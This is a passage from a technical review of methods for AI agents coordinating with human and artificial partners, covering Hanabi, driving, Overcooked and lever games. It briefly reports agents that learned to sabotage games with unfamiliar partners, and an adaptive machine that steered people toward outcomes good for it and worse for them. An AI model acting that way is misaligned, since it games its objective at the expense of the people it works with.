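| Fable's programs, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |
| Hybrid based on Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

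(Off-Belief Learning has 19.70 with the proxies here and 21.04 in the challenge. Chirra and colleagues averaged over four trained agents, which may explain the difference.)

With the text, Fable's score with Will-Hanabi rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. Even without the text, Fable did far better than Off-Belief Learning, probably because it already knew the conventions. Fable earned 86% of the points on questions about them.

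The text didn't help Fable play with the proxies. Its score fell from 19.34 to 18.17, which could be chance. The proxies learned from people who mix many techniques, but the text covers only the first level. An agent can follow the written rules well without becoming a better partner for players who use them loosely.

Turning the text into working code is also difficult. GPT-5.5's programs scored 16.76 in self-play without the conventions and 11.40 with them. But the stronger models could learn the finesse from the text, which Off-Belief Learning agents lack. When a finesse was possible in a three-player game, Astra's programs gave the required hint 43% of the time with the conventions and 0.35% without them.

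The programs still score about three points less in self-play than the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues think this is because it is hard to write code that draws the right inferences from a long history of hints. Their hybrid trains a new neural network by self-play, but adds a penalty when the network departs from the program:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\big].$$

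Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the ordinary self-play loss, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the action the program would take, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The penalty is 0.14 if the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.60 if the probability is 0.05. The network can still depart from the program when doing so earns enough points. InstructRL also steers self-play with text, but it uses a language model's answers about individual moves.

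The hybrids match the best neural agents in self-play and score highest with both the proxies and Will-Hanabi. They score slightly higher with Will-Hanabi than the bot does with itself.

### Why this isn't a translation layer

The written guide explains what hints mean to the people who use them, and the finished program acts on those meanings and gives hints that those people should recognise. This is much of what a translator does, but a translator connects people to an agent that already knows how to play, while a coding agent produces a new player. The language model's parameters stay fixed, but the model writes the program and doesn't play. The hybrid is also a new player, because its network learned Hanabi from scratch under the program's guidance. Neither player changes the Off-Belief Learning agent, which still scores 5.19 with Will-Hanabi.

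If a new program takes two hours to make, there is less reason to keep an old agent, at least in a game with clear rules and a fast simulator. A translator is still useful when replacing the agent is expensive or risky. It is also useful when nobody has written down the group's conventions, because Cope and McBurney's method needs only recordings. Most people who work together don't have a guide as thorough as the one Hanabi enthusiasts have.

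Given the conventions and a record of the frozen agent's games, a language model could also try to write the translator as a program that converts hints in both directions. Chirra and colleagues didn't attempt this. The score with Will-Hanabi would show how much of the shortfall comes from the meaning of hints and how much from conventions the frozen agent can't express, such as the finesse.

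## Can an agent learn its partner's conventions instead?

Without a written guide like the one for Hanabi, an agent can learn its partners' conventions only from their actions, either before the first game or during play.

### A few observations added to self-play

Self-play in a driving simulator can teach an agent to steer and avoid other cars, but the agent may learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. Learning which side to use takes far less information than learning to drive. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, provide that information through a small sample of situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that members of the group took in them.

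They train all the players together in simulation and give each player $i$ its own part of the sample, $D_i$. Training maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is the player's expected reward with the other simulated players, $\pi_{-i}$. The sum is higher when the player gives the observed actions a high probability. If the agent keeps right with probability 0.5 where a group member kept right, that observation contributes −0.69, compared with −0.05 at a probability of 0.95. Both sides of the road earn the same reward, so a slight push early in training can decide between them.

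Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse a simpler process, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's policy. The starting policies that lead to a convention form its *basin of attraction*. Observations enlarge the basin by overwriting parts of the starting policy.

An invented example is a road with three stretches, where the penalty for changing sides is larger than the reward for matching the other driver on one stretch. The best reply is to stay on the side that the other driver uses most. Four of the eight possible starting policies then lead to both drivers keeping right. One observation of a group member on the right raises this to six, and observations on two different stretches raise it to all eight. If there is no penalty for changing sides, the best reply copies the other driver on each stretch. Only one of the eight starting policies then leads to both drivers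 keeping right everywhere, and guaranteeing that outcome takes an observation on each stretch. A few observations are therefore enough when one choice determines many others, but a code made of unrelated words needs an observation for each word.

The proof that observations never shrink the basin applies only to games in which moving one player closer to a convention never moves the other's best reply away from it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) states more broadly that starting from a model trained on these observations can only help, but the theorem doesn't cover other games. The method also requires that the group already have a stable convention and that the sample include situations in which the possible conventions differ.

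In a traffic game with ten cars, separate training runs settled on driving on either the left or the right. Twenty observations, two per car, were enough for a new agent to fit in with nine cars that already shared a convention. Behaviour cloning couldn't learn to drive from that few observations.

In a second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. Each landmark had its own symbol, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes. A clone could learn to speak because it only had to learn three symbols, but it failed as a listener because it also had to learn to move.

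In the third game, players got a small, safe reward for gathering plants and a larger one if both reached a stag together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting gives no reward until the partner is good at it. Agents whose training included a moderate number of observations of hunters often learned to hunt, and they got more reward than those trained by ordinary self-play.

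All the partners in these tests were programs. Each new group requires a new training run, which took 800,000 episodes in the traffic game. A sample can also be too small, as Cornelisse and colleagues found with ten minutes of human driving.

### Separate parts for the task and the partner

To avoid relearning the task for every partner, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the policy in two. A task module $g$ suggests actions and summarises the situation as a list of numbers, $z$. A separate module $h_i$ for each partner $i$ reads $z$ and adjusts the suggestions:

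$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g(a \mid s)\, h_i(a \mid z).$$

Dividing by $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent practises with $n$ partners in turn, using the same $g$ and the appropriate $h_i$, and learns from the reward. Nothing so far stops the partner modules from learning the task too, so training also penalises the distance between the task module's suggestions and the agent's average behaviour across partners:

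$$D(s) = \sum_a \Big| g(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s) \Big|.$$

Suppose only lever 1 earns a reward in situation A, while levers 2 and 4 earn equal rewards in situation B. If half of the training partners pull lever 2 in B and half pull lever 4, the task module learns to favour lever 1 in A and to give levers 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each in B. A partner module that favours lever 2 by nine to one changes those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. For a new partner, the program keeps the task module and starts a fresh partner module, so the agent pulls lever 1 in A from the start and tries only levers 2 and 4 in B.

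The partner module resembles a translation layer because it isolates what is specific to one partner. But the division between partner and task modules comes from training with several partners, so nobody can simply attach a partner module to an agent that has already finished self-play. Shih and colleagues also keep training both modules with a new partner rather than freezing the agent, and they freeze partner modules only when familiar partners face a new task. The task module may need more training if the new partner uses a lever that no earlier partner did, because the old module gives that lever almost no probability.

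Another difference is that Cope and McBurney's translators learn from recordings, whereas a new partner module learns from rewards in live games, so the partner has to put up with the module's mistakes while it learns.

In a simple lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, the divided policy adapted to new artificial partners better than both a single shared network and a divided policy trained without the penalty. The underlying model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation is no evidence of its choice in another. This assumption is cautious for driving, where seeing one car on the right is evidence of which side cars use along the whole road.

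Shih and colleagues also tested whether people keep their conventions when the task changes. Twenty-three pairs played a lever game from separate rooms, then moved to a new version. On their first try at it, they coordinated much better where the two good levers were unchanged than where there was a new pair. This supports keeping a partner module for a familiar person, although the study included no agents.

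### Finding conventions to practise with

A policy can only learn to tell conventions apart if its training partners use different ones. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, generate them one at a time with a method called CoMeDi. Each new convention $\pi_n$ should do well with itself but badly with $\pi^*$, the earlier convention that suits it best. Training minimises

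$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*).$$

With only the first two terms, agents can cheat. An agent might put a plate in an odd place to see whether its partner picks it up. If the partner doesn't, the agent recognises it as a stranger and sabotages the game, even though both would otherwise cook in the same way.

The third term, *mixed-play*, discourages this sabotage. The program starts a game with a random mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switches to the familiar pairing at a random moment and counts the score from there. An agent that meets an unexpected response may still end up playing with its usual partner, so sabotage can lower its score. In a game where two players balance on a line, agents trained without mixed-play stepped off it in 16% of games with the earlier convention. Agents trained with a moderate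 weight on mixed-play never did. Too much weight made the new convention similar to the old one.

Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on eight such conventions and had 25 people play Overcooked with it in a ring-shaped kitchen. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that only made partners' actions differ, and 2.08 for self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

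For 20 of the 25 people, the convention that most often matched their play was the one learned by plain self-play. Yet the self-play agent scored worst, presumably because nobody followed that convention all the time. Practising with several conventions may therefore help partly because it prepares an agent for departures from the common one. Sarkar and colleagues leave to future work an agent that uses the history of play to adapt to each person.

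### Recognising a strategy during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which does use that history. Like GAMMA, it represents each player's style as a list of numbers. It then sorts these styles into $K$ clusters and trains an agent that receives its partner's cluster as an input. In a real game nobody supplies the cluster, so the program keeps a weight $w_c$ for each one and updates it at every step:

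1. Each cluster's model gives probabilities for the partner's next action, and the agent acts as if the cluster with the largest weight were correct.
2. The program observes the partner's action $a$ and computes each cluster's loss, $\ell_c = -\log p(a \mid z_c, o)$.
3. It multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_c}$ and rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives $\tilde{w}_c$.
4. It then moves a little weight back to every cluster: $w_c = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \alpha/K$.

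In an example with two clusters, "cook" and "server", $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the partner keeps fetching onions, an action with probability 0.8 for a cook and 0.2 for a server. The weight on "cook" rises from 0.5 to 0.77 after one action and 0.89 after two, then levels off at about 0.93. If the partner then switches to an action with the opposite probabilities, the weight falls to 0.75 and then 0.44, so the agent changes its response after two actions. Without step 4, the agent would need to see 21 actions typical of a server to outweigh twenty typical of a cook.

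When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without step 4 failed to adjust and lost reward. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than GAMMA and an agent trained on a varied population. It did worse than the second of these agents with simulated partners in a kitchen that forces a strict division of labour. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the clusters predict the partner's actions, and a good prediction doesn't ensure a good response. If no cluster resembles the partner, the agent can only use the nearest one.

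*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to partners without clusters, using a network that takes the last five games with the current partner as input and predicts the action that an agent trained for that partner would take. The network learned this from 36 pairs of agents, each made up of a partner with a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and an agent trained to suit that partner. Its parameters don't change during play.

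Thirty-six people each played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the best rival, and half of the participants preferred CooT. They rated its adaptivity 3.1, only slightly above the best rival's 2.9. After a sudden change of simulated partner, CooT took one to six games to recover. It did worse when it read more than five past games. Wang and colleagues attribute this to outdated information, since earlier games become a poorer guide to the partner's current behavior as CooT adapts.

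### Leading a partner to a better convention

An agent that always follows its partner may settle for a poor convention when the partner would have accepted a better one. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, address this by training agents at three levels. Each level-0 agent follows one convention. Each level-1 agent learns to adapt to several conventions, but not all. The level-2 agent trains with both kinds of partner and has to discover what each one can do.

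Suppose a partner pulls a lever worth 0.4 points in a game of 20 rounds, and another lever is worth 1. An agent that copies the partner from the start earns 8 points. An agent that first tries the better lever for four rounds earns 16 points if the partner then switches to it, but 6.4 if the partner never switches and the agent gives up. Trying the better lever earns more on average than copying if the chance that the partner will switch is above one in six.

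Sriraman and colleagues report that when some conventions are worth more than others, ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and loses up to 5% with fixed ones. The table compares ConventionPlay with the best rival in each setting, with scores scaled to a maximum of 100. In the first game players choose matching actions, in the second they meet at a landmark, and in the third they build an object with different tools.

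| Game | Values of the conventions | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | some differ | 41.2 | 41.8 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Matching | all differ | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmark | some differ | 65.8 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 62.9 |
| Landmark | all differ | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
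| Building | some differ | 74.3 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 53.8 |
| Building | all differ | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The loss is usually small, though it reaches seven points in one version of the building game. That game also has the largest gains, because two adaptive agents can get stuck waiting for each other to commit. In the matching game, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds trying to get an unyielding partner to switch conventions, while most rival methods adopted the partner's convention within three. All the partners were programs, and a person might find six rounds of this irritating.

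### When the person is learning too

People adapt to their partners whether or not the designers planned for it. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only the person adapted in 12 others, and only the AI did in eight. The remaining 23 used single-shot designs, in which neither could adapt.

Two learners can undo each other's progress, like the lever players who copy each other and keep swapping. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in a kitchen with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. Existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% of the time with adaptive ones. Two adaptive agents trained together succeeded 100% of the time with each other but only 18.75% of the time with partners they hadn't trained with.

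NestRL trains its agents in sequence, much as ConventionPlay does. It first trains adaptive partners to work with fixed, hand-designed policies, then freezes those partners and trains the final agent with them. Because only one side learns at a time, the two can't invent a private signal. The final agent succeeded 82% of the time with adaptive partners it hadn't trained with, and the same training raised the existing methods' success rates to between 68% and 92%.

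The adaptive partners usually waited to see which recipe the other player chose, so the final agent learned to choose first, which it did in about 80% of games. This works well with a partner who waits, but the test partners had the same kind of training as the practice partners, so the results may not carry over to a partner who also insists on choosing first.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play with NestRL and with PACE, the strongest existing method. Teams completed 79.6% of deliveries with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, and they improved over the five games of a round only with NestRL. The improvement can't be credited to the agent alone, because the people were also learning, and an agent that commits early is easier for them to learn.

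How fast a machine adapts can also change which actions the person and the machine settle on. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the person's action $h$ and the machine's hidden action $m$. The machine had a different function to reduce, $\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$, which is lowest for a given $h$ when $m = h$.

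When the machine adjusted slowly, the 20 participants ended near the point where neither side could gain by changing its action alone. When it adjusted quickly, $m$ followed $h$ almost immediately, so people could in effect choose both numbers and ended up with a lower cost. In another experiment with 20 different people, the machine varied its rule for responding to them and kept the changes that lowered its own cost. This led people to the outcome that was best for the machine and worse for them, even though they were still making the best replies they could. In a fully cooperative game, the machine and the person would share the same cost, but the way the machine learns could still influence which convention the pair adopts.

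The same choice between staying fixed and adapting applies to a translator. Suppose a cook first says "bring an onion" and, after a few games, shortens it to "one more". A translator fitted to the early games may mistranslate the new phrase. But if the translator changes after every game, the cook may replace a phrase it mistranslated, only for the replacement to stop working. Users of the rotated mouse could learn a mapping that stayed the same for ten attempts, which suggests updating a translator only occasionally. CooT's trouble with old games suggests giving recent ones more weight at each update. Neither experiment involved translated messages, so the best interval between updates remains unknown.
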